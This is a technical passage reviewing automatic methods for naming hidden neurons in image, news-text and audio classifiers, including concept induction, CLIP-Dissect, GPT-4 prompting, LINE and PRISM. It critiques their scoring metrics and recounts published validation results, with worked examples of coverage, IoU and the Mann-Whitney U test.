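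By default, ECII discards every class that appears in both the positive and the negative examples, which could affect the labels more. With hundreds of photographs in N, this would remove most common objects and leave the rare ones. The January 2023 list for neuron 5 begins with tables and floors, which suggests that the researchers had switched the setting off for that run. Some later labels, such as "spatula, nuts", are what one would expect with the setting on.

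### Coverage, and how it can mislead

ECII ranks expressions by coverage, the share of examples that an expression sorts correctly:

coverage(E) = (positives that fit E + negatives that don't fit E) ÷ (all positives and negatives)

Suppose a neuron has four photographs in P and six in N. "Crosswalk" fits three of the photographs in P and one in N. It therefore sorts eight of the ten correctly, three from P and five from N, so its coverage is 0.8.

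Coverage gives every photograph the same weight, so when one set is much larger than the other, it mostly determines the score. On the larger ADE20K problem, for example, DL-Learner returned "contains something", which fits every photograph and so sorts all the positives correctly and all the negatives wrongly. Its score of 0.375 is the share of examples that were positive. A description that fitted no photograph would have scored 0.625.

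For a hidden neuron, the imbalance can be much greater, since few images come close to its highest activation and many barely activate it. For example, suppose P has 10 photographs and N has 990.

| Expression | Positives that fit | Negatives that fit | Coverage | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 9 | 20 | 0.979 | 0.46 |
| Piano and bathtub | 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Accordion | 1 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.18 |
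| Any object | 10 | 990 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

"Crosswalk" is clearly the best description of this neuron, but it ranks third. "Piano and bathtub" ranks second although it fits none of the photographs, because it classifies all 990 negatives correctly. "Accordion" ranks first because one of the ten positives shows an accordion.

In their August 2023 paper, Dalal and colleagues mention that the F-measure could replace coverage. The F-measure is twice the number of positives that fit an expression, divided by the number of positives plus the number of all photographs that fit it. For "crosswalk", that is 18 ÷ (10 + 29), or 0.46. The F-measure doesn't count negatives that an expression correctly leaves out, so "piano and bathtub" drops to 0 and "crosswalk" moves to the top.

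### Paper towels and a jar

One label in the published table for the scene classifier looks like a result of this weakness. Neuron 60 is labelled "paper_towels, jar", with a coverage of 0.999, but when the researchers collected 87 new pictures using those words, none activated the neuron.

The table doesn't give the sizes of P and N, but the coverage score limits what they could have been. Together they contain at most 1,370 images, so a score that rounds to 0.999 means the label misclassified only one or two. A label that fits no photograph misclassifies every image in P, so if "paper_towels, jar" was such a label, P contained only one or two images.

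P may well have been small for neuron 60, which seems to be almost always inactive, as only 1.2% of the non-target pictures activated it. The 80% threshold also depends only on the highest activation, so if one photograph gives a neuron an activation of 10 and the next highest is 7.9, P has one member. If P was larger, most of its photographs did show paper towels and a jar, and the label failed for some other reason. The published figures don't show which is the case.

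The explanation fits the SUN2012 network more easily. Neuron 34 in that network has the label "little_bear, cabinet_dresser", a coverage of 0.96 and a target rate of 0%. The researchers used 793 images to name the network's neurons, so a label with a coverage of 0.96 could have sorted up to 35 of them wrongly. If P had no more than 35 images, the label could have reached that coverage without fitting any image. About 55% of the non-target images activated neuron 34, so it is not rarely active either.

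A label can also sort every image correctly and still be a poor predictor of which new pictures activate the neuron. Neuron 28's label, "flooring, fluorescent_tube", has a coverage of 1.000. With at most 1,370 images, one mistake would have lowered the score to 0.999 or less, so the label fits all of P and none of N. Yet only 38.3% of the new pictures of flooring and fluorescent tubes activated the neuron, compared with 33.2% of other pictures.

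Chance may explain this. If 1,000 object names appear in the photographs, there are 499,500 possible pairs. When P is small, some pair is likely to fit every image in P and none in N by luck. Coverage can't reveal this, because it is calculated on the same images the program used to choose the label.

Across the whole table, coverage hardly predicts which labels the researchers later confirmed. It averaged 0.993 for the 20 confirmed labels and 0.992 for the other 30. Of the 12 labels with a coverage of at least 0.999, only four were confirmed, compared with 16 of the other 38. Dalal and colleagues would have rejected labels with low coverage, but every active neuron's label scored above 0.960, so they rejected none on that basis.

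Small differences in coverage are also too unreliable to rank candidates by. For neuron 1, "cross_walk" took both first and second place with a score of 0.994, and "bushes, bush" came third with 0.993. That gap of 0.001 amounts to one or two photographs. The researchers also tested the third-place label on new pictures, and 48% of those activated the neuron, compared with 89% for crosswalks. The ranking was right here, but a couple of different photographs could have changed it.

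### What the logic is good for

The main attraction of the method is that anyone can trace a label back through the logical steps that produced it, which is why Dalal and colleagues call it a "white-box" system. Someone who doubts the label "cross_walk" can list the photographs in P, see which have a crosswalk among their annotations, and follow the subclass links used for the rest. This is an advantage over asking a large neural network such as GPT-4 or CLIP for a label, since those networks are as hard to inspect as the one they are supposed to explain.

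For neuron 1, Dalal and colleagues point out that at least two of the strongly activating photographs they show may not contain a crosswalk. At a coverage of 0.994, at most eight images in total are wrongly sorted. Such exceptions would be a good starting point for finding out what else activates the neuron.

The other advantage is control over the vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect, which the researchers compared with their own method, took its labels from a list of 20,000 common English words. They argue that such a list is too coarse for fields like genetics or medical diagnosis, and doesn't let users define how the words relate to each other. With concept induction, a hospital could replace the Wikipedia hierarchy with one built from medical terms, but someone would have to build that hierarchy, and the hospital would need scans annotated with its terms.

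It's less clear how much the two million categories helped with the scene classifier. The hierarchy is supposed to let the program generalise from cars and trucks to motor vehicles, but most of the published labels name particular objects, such as "night_table", "fire_hydrant" and "saucepan". A program with a plain list of the annotated objects could probably have produced many of them. Dalal and colleagues didn't compare the hierarchy with such a list.

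### What the method needs and what it leaves out

Concept induction can only use what annotators have written down, and most image collections are less well annotated than ADE20K. The problem is greater for other kinds of data. When Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues applied their approach to a network that sorts news stories, they had no object lists, so they dropped ECII. They picked out prominent nouns from the texts that activated each neuron, removed those that were also frequent in the other texts, and looked up the rest in WordNet. This may be a sensible way to name neurons, but it doesn't use logical inference from a knowledge base.

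Exact matching of names avoids false matches between words that merely look similar, but it misses pairs such as "cross_walk" and "crosswalk", which differ by one character. It can also match a word to the wrong meaning. "Nuts" could be food or hardware, and the spelling doesn't show which one the annotator meant. The hierarchy also contains duplicates and near-synonyms, which the program can combine into conjunctions that add nothing. The SUN2012 labels include "microwave, microwave" and "toy, plaything".

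The hierarchy has its own errors. *Machine Knowledge* lists Wikipedia's category system among taxonomies that may be "unclean", and Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic rules used to build their hierarchy left some imperfections. A wrong subclass link can produce a wrong label even if the program makes no mistake. A user who traces the label back may be able to find the bad link.

The method does not use images with activations between the two thresholds to choose a name, and for neuron 1 these include typical photographs of crosswalks. The median activation for the 47 test photographs from the web was 4.13, well inside the unused range of 2.18 to 8.72.

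The thresholds have little justification. In January 2023, the researchers tried three ways of dividing the images. The first put everything at or above half the maximum activation in P and the rest in N. The second used the same P but kept only images with zero activation in N, and the third kept that N but put every image with positive activation in P. They later replaced these with thresholds of 80% and 20%, which they called ad hoc in August and still call their "best guess" in the 2026 journal article. The stricter thresholds sharpen the contrast between the two sets, but they also make P smaller, which gives chance more influence and worsens the coverage problem.

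### A traceable label can still be wrong

Suppose a neuron responds to shiny white tiles, but the annotators never marked tiles. The photographs that activate it most would mainly show bathrooms, where the annotators did mark toilets and soap dishes. Concept induction might then produce "flusher, soap_dish", the actual label of neuron 56. The annotations and subclass links would be correct and the coverage high, but the label would name things that the neuron doesn't respond to.

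Dalal and colleagues think neurons probably respond partly to features such as lines, round shapes, contrast and colour. Their knowledge base doesn't describe these features, so better reasoning alone wouldn't produce labels for them.

The derivation also reveals less about the network than "white-box" might suggest, because all it takes from the network is which images belong in P and which in N. It explains why the program chose a label given those two sets, but without using the network's weights it can't explain why the neuron activated on the images in P.

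For this reason, the researchers treat each label as a hypothesis and test it on pictures that played no part in choosing it.

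## Naming a neuron with annotated images, vision-language models and language models

Concept induction is one of several automatic ways to name a neuron. Network Dissection compares where a neuron responds in a photograph with outlines drawn by annotators. CLIP-Dissect uses a second neural network that scores how well a word fits a picture. Researchers can also give a language model lists of objects and ask what the activating images have in common. Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with CLIP-Dissect and the language model GPT-4 on the scene classifier's 64 neurons. They concluded that concept induction did best, but their figures only partly support this.

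### Matching activation maps to outlined objects

David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection in 2017 for convolutional layers, where each channel produces a grid of numbers. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and marks the positions with very high activation, commonly the top 0.5% of the channel's values. It then compares these positions with the pixels that annotators have marked as crosswalk, road and so on. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, define over the whole image collection:

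IoU = positions both active and marked ÷ positions active, marked or both

The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label. Suppose a channel is active at 40 positions and annotators marked 60 as crosswalk, with 30 positions in both sets. The union is 70 positions, so the IoU is 30/70, or 0.43. If "road" covers 38 of the 40 active positions but also 262 others, its IoU is 38/302, or 0.13. A label therefore scores lower if it is too broad or misses part of the response.

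In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended the method to combinations of concepts joined with "and", "or" and "and not". If railings cover eight of the remaining active positions and two inactive ones, "crosswalk or railing" has an IoU of 38/72, or 0.53. Such combinations suit polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

Testing every combination would have taken about 280 trillion operations in Mu and Andreas's setting. They instead used beam search, which keeps only the best few formulas at each length and extends those. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU under the same restrictions. They found that, where concepts overlapped, beam search had missed the best formula for 10–40% of neurons. Even the best formula can only use concepts that a person or another model has outlined in the images.

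Network Dissection doesn't suit the scene classifier's dense layer because that layer has no activation maps. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried filling a map with each neuron's single activation value for one network, but warned that the method was not designed for this. The resulting labels had a correlation of only 0.03 with the neurons' activations, compared with 0.12 for a convolutional layer in another network.

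### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect needs no annotations. It uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, which can score how well any text matches any image. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), which adapts the method to breast scans, describes the steps. The software takes a collection of images and a list of words, and CLIP scores every image against every word. The software also records the neuron's activation for each image, then picks the word whose scores best match these activations.

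The comparison uses a form of pointwise mutual information. In simplified form, the score for a word is:

score = log p(word | activating images) − λ log p(word)

The first term is high if the word fits the images that activate the neuron. The second lowers the score of words that fit most images, and λ sets the size of this penalty. Without the penalty, "room" might score highest for every neuron that responds to something indoors. The full method weights images by how strongly they activate the neuron, rather than dividing them into two sets.

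CLIP-Dissect chooses from a list of 20,000 common English words and can pick odd or abstract ones. Dalal and colleagues got "mississauga" for neuron 31 of the scene classifier, and *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives "fostering" and "bibliographic" as examples from another network. However, CLIP-Dissect also found some suitable concepts in that second network that Network Dissection missed.

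### Asking a language model

For the third method, Dalal and colleagues kept the positive and negative images from concept induction but replaced ECII, the program that searches for a logical description, with GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 the names of the objects in the images, not the photographs themselves. The prompt covered all the positive images but only one negative image per class, because including every negative would have made it too long. They asked for the top three "classes of objects or general scenario" that the positive images had and the negative ones did not, and used one of the three answers as the label.

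The wording of the prompt clearly affected the labels. ECII could only name objects and categories of objects, whereas GPT-4 mostly named scenes, such as "Street Scene" and "Living Room". Five of GPT-4's labels name scene types that the network was trained to recognise. These labels may be accurate, but a user can't tell from "Bathroom" whether the neuron responds to toilets, tiles or the whole room.

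### The comparison on the scene classifier

The researchers tested every label on new pictures from Google Images, using the label as the search term. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of its target images activated the neuron, then ran a significance test on pictures they had held back. The averages below come from the published rates for each neuron.

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
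|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the published results | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Average target rate | 59% | 36% | 74% |
| Average non-target rate | 41% | 42% | 41% |
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Neurons whose label also passed the significance test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Distinct labels that passed, as reported | 19 | 5 | 12 |
| Distinct labels that passed, recounted | 18 | 5 | 14 |

GPT-4 ranks first if we count neurons, and concept induction ranks first if we count distinct labels. Dalal and colleagues prefer to count distinct labels, arguing that a repeated label adds no new insight. That makes sense for someone who wants the layer to detect as many different things as possible. But if four neurons respond to living rooms, giving all four the same name is correct, and variety elsewhere in the layer doesn't help someone who wants to know what a particular neuron does.

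Some of the reported counts are wrong. Concept induction had 20 confirmed neurons, but "skyscraper" appears twice and "building" failed the significance test, which leaves 18 distinct labels. The researchers give 19 in one place and 18 in another. For GPT-4, they seem to have subtracted two from 14 distinct labels because two neurons failed the test. But the labels of those neurons, "Living Room" and "Urban Street Scene", both passed on other neurons, so all 14 remain. One of the two failures also looks like a misprint, because the table gives neuron 31 a p-value of 0.164, but its z-score of −2.4 corresponds to about 0.016. With that corrected, 26 of GPT-4's 27 confirmed neurons pass.

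These corrections narrow concept induction's lead in distinct labels from seven to four. The lead is slightly stronger than this count implies, because GPT-4's 14 labels include near-duplicates such as "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene", or "Bathroom" and "Bathroom Interior". Concept induction has fewer, although "road" and "road, car" are close.

Another table in the article makes concept induction look better than it should, because the researchers counted neurons for concept induction but distinct labels for GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect. The table shows 14 "high-relevance" concepts for concept induction, with target rates of at least 90% on the held-back pictures, against 10 for GPT-4 and four for CLIP-Dissect. GPT-4 has 19 if neurons are counted for all three methods.

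The average rates are more informative than these counts because they include the labels that failed. GPT-4's labels had a higher target rate than concept induction's and almost the same non-target rate. The non-target rates aren't strictly comparable, because each method's non-target images were found by searching for that method's other labels. This probably raised GPT-4's non-target rate, since images found with "Kitchen Scene" counted as non-target images for a neuron labelled "Kitchen".

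### CLIP-Dissect's suspicious results

CLIP-Dissect's results are so poor that the researchers probably made a mistake in running it. For 31 of the 48 neurons, pictures of the labelled concept activated the neuron less often than other pictures did. With random labels, this should happen for only about half of the neurons.

Concept induction labelled neuron 48 "road" and GPT-4 labelled it "Urban Street Scene", and in both cases at least 99% of the target images activated it. CLIP-Dissect labelled it "bedroom", but only 9% of the target images for that label activated it. CLIP-Dissect also labelled neuron 51 "bedroom", though the other methods linked it to roads and streets, and neuron 63 "bathroom", though they linked it to skyscrapers and cityscapes. A mismatch between the order of the images and the order of the recorded activations could produce errors like these, but the cause isn't clear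 from the published figures. The CLIP-Dissect results also omit neurons 57 and 60, supposedly because no image activated them, although both appear as active in the results for the other two methods.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence against CLIP-Dissect, which has done much better elsewhere.

### Which descriptions people prefer

In *Concept Induction using LLMs*, Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024) asked people to compare descriptions from humans, ECII and GPT-4. The study used 45 pairs of image sets, such as bakeries versus apartment buildings, with eight photographs in each set. Each description was a list of seven concepts meant to distinguish the first set from the second. The human lists combined the answers of three people who had looked at the photographs, while ECII and GPT-4 used object names as input.

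Participants saw two descriptions at a time and chose the more accurate one. After excluding people who failed more than one attention check, the researchers analysed the answers of 265 participants, each of whom had judged 15 pairs of image sets. This gave 3,975 choices for each comparison:

| Comparison | Choices for the first | Choices for the second | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or ECII | 3,282 | 693 | 83% |
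| Human or GPT-4 | 2,762 | 1,213 | 69% |
| GPT-4 or ECII | 2,514 | 1,461 | 63% |

The published numbers of participants don't add up. The researchers say they recruited 300 people, but the groups they report total 310: 253 who failed no checks, 22 who failed one and 35 who failed more. If 253 is a misprint for 243, both the total of 300 and the 265 in the analysis are right.

GPT-4 did better than ECII overall, but ECII won for 12 of the 45 pairs and tied for two. For hotel rooms and cockpits, participants chose ECII's description 79 times and GPT-4's 11 times. GPT-4 beat the human description for eight pairs, including the bakeries, where the human list contained the irrelevant word "women". GPT-4's worst answers named things that weren't there. It gave "Public Transport" as a feature of beauty salons, perhaps because the object names included words like "trolley car" and "tramcar".

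The study measured how well people thought the descriptions fitted sets of images, and did not involve neurons. A neuron that activates on bakeries might respond to round shapes on shelves, in which case "bakery" would describe the photographs very well but the neuron poorly. The preference for GPT-4 is evidence that its labels are easier to understand, which matters for a tool like ConceptLens, but not that they describe the neurons accurately.

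### Newer comparisons

Dalal and colleagues tried only one way of prompting GPT-4, a model released in 2023, for neuron labels. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 100 neurons from each of two networks trained on ImageNet. They scored each label by the correlation, across all the images, between the neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept. This score takes weak activations into account, and it is low if the neuron often activates without the concept or stays inactive when the concept is present.

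Having people check every image for every label would have cost about $108,000. The researchers instead selected 90 images per label, favouring those likely to affect the correlation most, and corrected for this selection in the calculation. The final study cost $720.

Linear explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.19 when limited to one concept per neuron. CLIP-Dissect came second with 0.16. Three other methods scored about 0.12, including two that use language models, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA. In Describe-and-Dissect, a language model summarises captions of the images that activate the neuron most. In MAIA, a language model, here GPT-4o, runs its own experiments by generating and editing images. MAIA cost $65 to $116 per 100 neurons.

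Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model methods did poorly because they describe only the strongest activations and their quality varies from neuron to neuron. Linear explanations fit the whole range of activations. Two of the researchers had created both linear explanations and CLIP-Dissect, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, but they had also worked on Describe-and-Dissect, which came last. Even the best single label accounted for less than 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation (the square of its 0.19 correlation), although rating errors probably lowered this figure.

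A language model can do better with feedback. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten candidate labels for a neuron. A small language model uses their scores to suggest a new label, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general label based on the top three. For one neuron, the process moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, the winning label came from the language model for 25% of neurons and from the starting vocabulary for the rest.

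LINE achieved an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. AUC is the probability that a random picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a random control picture, so 0.5 is chance. But this test also used generated pictures, made by the same generator that LINE uses. When the researchers switched LINE to a different generator, its scores fell but it stayed ahead. They also measured correlation on real images, where LINE was best overall but Describe-and-Dissect beat it on both networks trained to recognise scenes. They did not compare LINE with linear explanations, so the two studies don't establish which method is best.

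LINE's search favours labels whose pictures strongly activate the neuron, without accounting for what else activates it. Concept induction and GPT-4 do use negative examples. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) applies this idea to newer models that process the images directly, and examines whether contrasting examples improve their labels, including for a network that classifies skin lesions.

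### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, any single name will be incomplete. A logical combination such as "dog or car" can name both, but it treats them as equally important. Linear explanations can weight them, as in "3 × dog + 2 × car". For one of the two networks in Oikarinen and colleagues' study, allowing about two concepts per neuron instead of one raised the correlation in an automatic test from 0.30 to 0.35. Another extension of Network Dissection divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and finds a formula for each, which could reveal a neuron that responds strongly to crosswalks and weakly to other stripes.

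In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) developed a method for describing neurons in language models. They collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sort them into five clusters by meaning, and have a language model describe each cluster. If the five descriptions are similar, the neuron probably has one meaning. Earlier work had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but this method gave it descriptions as different as quantities and personal experiences.

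More descriptions also mean more chances to be wrong. For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five had an average AUC of 0.85, but the average over all five was only 0.65. When the researchers swapped in descriptions from other neurons, the best of five still reached 0.65. The best description's score therefore overstates how good the description is unless readers compare it with the score for swapped descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) also groups the meanings of language-model neurons into clusters, but then uses the neuron's activations to refine the descriptions.

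Zaigrajew and colleagues get several descriptions from LINE by keeping its list of high-scoring labels. They warn that the search may explore only one of a neuron's meanings, since each new suggestion builds on earlier successes.

### Does the labelling method need to be transparent?

Dalal and colleagues recommend GPT-4 or CLIP-Dissect when time is short or broad labels are enough. For specialised work, they recommend concept induction because its reasoning can be traced and users can control the vocabulary. That control is now less of an advantage, since *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* handles a specialised field by using a version of CLIP for breast scans and a suitable list of concepts, though this approach requires a CLIP model for the field.

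Transparency matters less if researchers test every label on new images, because a good result supports a label from GPT-4 as much as one from ECII. In that case, GPT-4's higher average target rate outweighs the advantage of ECII's traceable reasoning.

Transparency is more useful when a label fails. GPT-4 called neuron 54 "Home Interior", but only 26% of the target images activated it, compared with 63% of the other images. Concept induction labelled the same neuron "skyscraper", and 99% of the target images for that label activated it. Nobody can trace GPT-4's mistake to its source, whereas they might be able to trace a bad label from ECII. Being able to trace mistakes matters most in fields like medicine, where new test images may be scarce.

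Users can use both methods within a layer. Concept induction produced confirmed labels for four neurons that GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4 did so for 11 that concept induction missed. Together they cover 31 of the 50 active neurons, although testing two labels per neuron makes it more likely that one passes by chance.

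## Testing a neuron's label on new inputs

The Kansas State group first measures how often a label's target images activate the neuron, then tests whether they activate it significantly more than other images do. A label can pass both steps even if its neuron responds to most images of any kind, so passing doesn't show that the neuron is specific to that label.

### Neuron 1 and its crosswalks

Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for "cross_walk" and downloaded the first results with a browser extension, keeping JPEG files of at least 224 by 224 pixels. Their stated limit was 200 pictures per label, but this search produced 233. For a two-part label such as "mountain, bushes", the results had to match both terms. The researchers don't mention checking what the pictures showed, which could matter for ambiguous labels like "slope" or "stem".

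The researchers used 186 of the crosswalk pictures for the first step, and 165 of these (88.7%) activated neuron 1. That is above the 80% needed to confirm the label, a cut-off they call "somewhat arbitrary". The rule does not account for how many other images activate the neuron.

If the 186 pictures were a random sample of crosswalk pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the neuron's true rate would be about 83% to 93%, entirely above the cut-off. But search engines tend to return clear, typical pictures, so the rate for crosswalks in ordinary street photographs could be lower.

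In the second step, 43 of the other 47 crosswalk pictures (91.5%) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of about 670 held-out pictures for other labels. The mean activation was 4.17 for the crosswalk pictures and 0.67 for the rest. The two sets of crosswalk pictures gave similar rates, so the first result was probably not due to chance in sampling. But both sets came from the same search, so they share any biases it had.

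Most of the crosswalk pictures shown as failing to activate the neuron were computer-generated rather than photographs, and one was mostly sky, with only a sign indicating a crosswalk. Pictures from other searches that did activate it included results for "central_reservation", "road, car" and "fire_hydrant". Dalal and colleagues suspect that other parts of the road triggered the neuron. Some of these pictures may also have contained crosswalks, since the researchers sorted them by search term.

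### The rule favours neurons that are often active

The caption to the results gives the activation threshold as 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the rates match those for any activation above zero. A crosswalk picture therefore counted as a success even if it barely activated neuron 1.

With such a low threshold, the rule is much easier to pass for neurons that are active most of the time. In the scene classifier, 12 neurons activated on more than 60% of their non-target images, and ten of these have confirmed labels, compared with ten of the other 38. On average, neurons with confirmed labels activate on 56% of their non-target images and the rest on 30%, whereas a user would want the confirmed neurons to have the lower rate.

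Neuron 0, labelled "building", passed because 89.0% of building pictures activated it, but so did 72.3% of other pictures. Neuron 23, labelled "fire_escape", failed because only 61.1% of fire escape pictures activated it, even though the rate for other pictures was just 18.3%. Fire escape pictures were over three times as likely as others to activate neuron 23, so its activation is better evidence for its label than neuron 0's is.

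### How the Mann-Whitney U test works

The second step uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two groups of numbers by rank. It suits neuron activations because it doesn't assume they follow a bell curve. They usually don't, since a ReLU turns so many of them into zeros.

Suppose three crosswalk pictures and four other pictures produce these activations:

| Rank | Activation | Picture |
|---|---|---|
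| 1 | 0 | Other |
| 2 | 0.3 | Other |
| 3 | 0.7 | Other |
| 4 | 1.5 | Crosswalk |
| 5 | 2.2 | Other |
| 6 | 3.9 | Crosswalk |
| 7 | 4.8 | Crosswalk |

The ranks of the crosswalk pictures add up to 4 + 6 + 7 = 17. Subtracting the lowest possible total for three pictures, 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, gives U = 11. U is also the number of pairs in which a crosswalk picture has a higher activation than a non-crosswalk picture. There are 12 such pairings, and the crosswalk picture is higher in 11 of them. A tie would count as half.

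If crosswalks made no difference to the neuron, any three of the seven ranks would be equally likely to belong to them. There are 35 such combinations, and two of them give a U of 11 or more. The p-value is therefore 2/35, or 0.057, which is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

For larger groups, software usually converts U into a z-score, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups:

z = (U − n₁n₂/2) ÷ √(n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12)

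The further z is from zero, the smaller the p-value. In the published results for concept induction, a negative z-score means that the target images had the higher activations. Neuron 1 has a z-score of −8.92 and a p-value below 0.00001. Neuron 0 was the only one of the 20 confirmed neurons whose p-value was not below 0.05.

### Significant does not mean selective

Neuron 43 has the label "central_reservation", meaning the strip that divides the two sides of a highway. In the second step, 97.5% of target images activated it, and so did 85.4% of non-target images. Its p-value is still below 0.00001, but a user who knows only that the neuron is active has learned almost nothing about whether the picture contains a central reservation.

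The test gave a clear result because it compares how strong the activations are, not just whether they are above zero. The median activation was 8.08 for target images and 3.60 for the rest. A user could use this difference by ignoring weak activations, and the group does this in its error margins by using several thresholds.

Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUC, which is more useful here than the p-value and was used earlier to compare LINE with other methods. The published z-scores imply an AUC of about 0.89 for neuron 1, 0.78 for neuron 43 and 0.56 for neuron 0, where 0.5 is chance.

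The p-value also depends on the number of images. Neuron 0 failed the test with a z-score of −1.28. With ten times as many images and the same pattern of activations, its z-score would have been about −4.0, which is highly significant, even though "building" would have been just as poor a label.

The test does catch some extreme cases. Akkamahadevi and colleagues repeated the procedure with other scenes and found a neuron labelled "counter and bulletin board" that easily passed the first step but failed the second, because it activated on 97.5% of target images and 96.9% of the others.

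### Twenty tests at once

Anyone who runs 20 tests with a cut-off of 0.05 can expect about one significant result by chance, even if none of the labels is any good. One of the journal's reviewers asked whether the p-values needed correcting for this. The researchers replied that many were below 0.00001 and would remain highly significant even after a conservative correction such as Bonferroni's, so correcting them would not change the conclusions.

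Of the 19 significant labels, 17 would also pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests (0.05/20 = 0.0025). The two that would fail are neuron 49 ("footboard, chain", p = 0.0049) and neuron 18 ("slope", p = 0.0209).

Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. All 19 labels pass, although "slope" passes only because the researchers used one-sided p-values here. They used two-sided ones for GPT-4's labels, and doubling the p-value for "slope" would make it fail.

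The researchers were therefore right that a correction changes little, but it wouldn't make the labels any more selective either. "Central_reservation" survives every version.

### A second set of scenes

In their March 2026 case study, Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on SUN2012. They collected up to 100 pictures per label, using 80% for the first step and the rest for the second. Of the 32 neurons whose labels passed the first step, 29 also had significant results in the second.

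They compare their 32 neurons for SUN2012 with 19 for ADE20K, but the 19 had passed both steps. A like-for-like comparison is 32 with 20 after the first step, or 29 with 19 after both. SUN2012 still has more neurons, but their labels are less varied than the total implies. The 32 neurons have only 24 distinct labels, and six share the label "snowy_mountain", which is almost the name of one of the ten scene types the network was trained to recognise.

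The study's best evidence for the method is that the label "crosswalk" appeared again in a network with a different design and different training images. In the first step, neuron 47 in this network activated on 81.3% of crosswalk pictures and 23.4% of others, similar to the 88.7% and 28.9% for neuron 1 in the ADE20K network.

Five of the 32 neurons fell below 80% on the held-out pictures, including "bedroom, duvet", which dropped from 85% to 65%. This is not surprising with only 20 held-out pictures per label, because a neuron with a true rate of exactly 80% would fall below 80% in 37% of such samples. If labels had to reach 80% again as well as be significant, 25 would remain. All 19 of the ADE20K labels would pass this stricter test.

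The non-target rates for repeated labels are probably a little too high, as with GPT-4's kitchen labels. In the second step, each published rate is a fraction of 1,260 pictures, 20 for each of the other 63 neurons. For a "snowy_mountain" neuron, these seem to include 100 pictures of snowy mountains found for the other five neurons with the same label. Removing them would lower the rate by around three to five percentage points.

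### Repetitions within ADE20K

Akkamahadevi and colleagues ran an automated version of the procedure on five sets of ADE20K scenes, training a new network for each. With the original ten scene types, 15 labels passed, compared with 19 in the first study. Two other sets of ten scene types produced 17 and 15 passing labels, although they contained only 983 and 676 images. A set of 30 scene types produced 19.

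A set of 50 scene types produced only seven, even though it had the most images. The researchers suggest that each new category had too few images, and that with more categories each neuron had to respond to a wider mix of things. Either would be a problem for larger networks, which often distinguish hundreds of categories.

They also note that neuron 22 was labelled "skyscraper" in the original study but "bus and autobus" after retraining, and they treat this as a sign that labels are sensitive to small changes. But the two neurons share only a number, so comparing them doesn't show how stable a label is. To measure that, researchers would have to keep the network fixed and vary the images or the thresholds.

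### News stories

Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, applied the test to an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order. They trained it to sort stories from the AG News collection into world news, sport, business, and science and technology, which it did with 90% accuracy. They again studied a layer of 64 neurons, and excluded 11 that never activated or had no usable label, leaving 53 candidates.

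They had no image search, so they asked GPT-4 to write 20 sentences containing each neuron's label and 20 without it, and used half for each step. They report that the first step confirmed 31 labels, though the full table in the group's later tutorial shows 32. On the second half of the sentences, 25 labels reached 80% again, and 23 of these were significant.

Ten sentences per group is very few. If eight out of ten activate a neuron, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 49% to 94%. A neuron with a true rate of 65% would pass the first step about a quarter of the time.

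The sentences also make the test too easy. In their tutorial, Dalal and colleagues give examples for neuron 1 of this network, labelled "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad". One target sentence describes a car bomb in a Baghdad market, while a non-target sentence is about a Boston university team using AI to predict the weather. A neuron that responded to any news about war, or to world news in general, would pass. The 25 labels that held up suggest this happened, because nearly all of them fit one of the network's four topics. Seven name places in the Middle East, seven are about sport, and six are about software.

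A more basic problem is that the z-scores and the activation percentages can't both be right if they describe the same sentences and use the same threshold. For 20 of the 25 neurons, Das and colleagues report a z-score of −3.7796, the most extreme value possible with ten sentences in each group, which means that every target sentence activated the neuron more than every non-target sentence did. But for 15 of these neurons, some target sentences fell below the activation threshold while some non-target sentences exceeded it. The total of 23 significant labels is therefore unreliable.

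### Music and instruments

Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, trained one network to recognise five music genres, with 94% accuracy, and another to recognise five instruments, with 81% accuracy. The input to each network was 57 measurements of a three-second clip, such as its energy and tempo. They turned extreme measurements into words. For example, a clip in the lowest quarter for energy was "soft", and one in the highest quarter was "loud". DL-Learner, the older program for concept induction, then combined these words into labels such as "noisy and soft".

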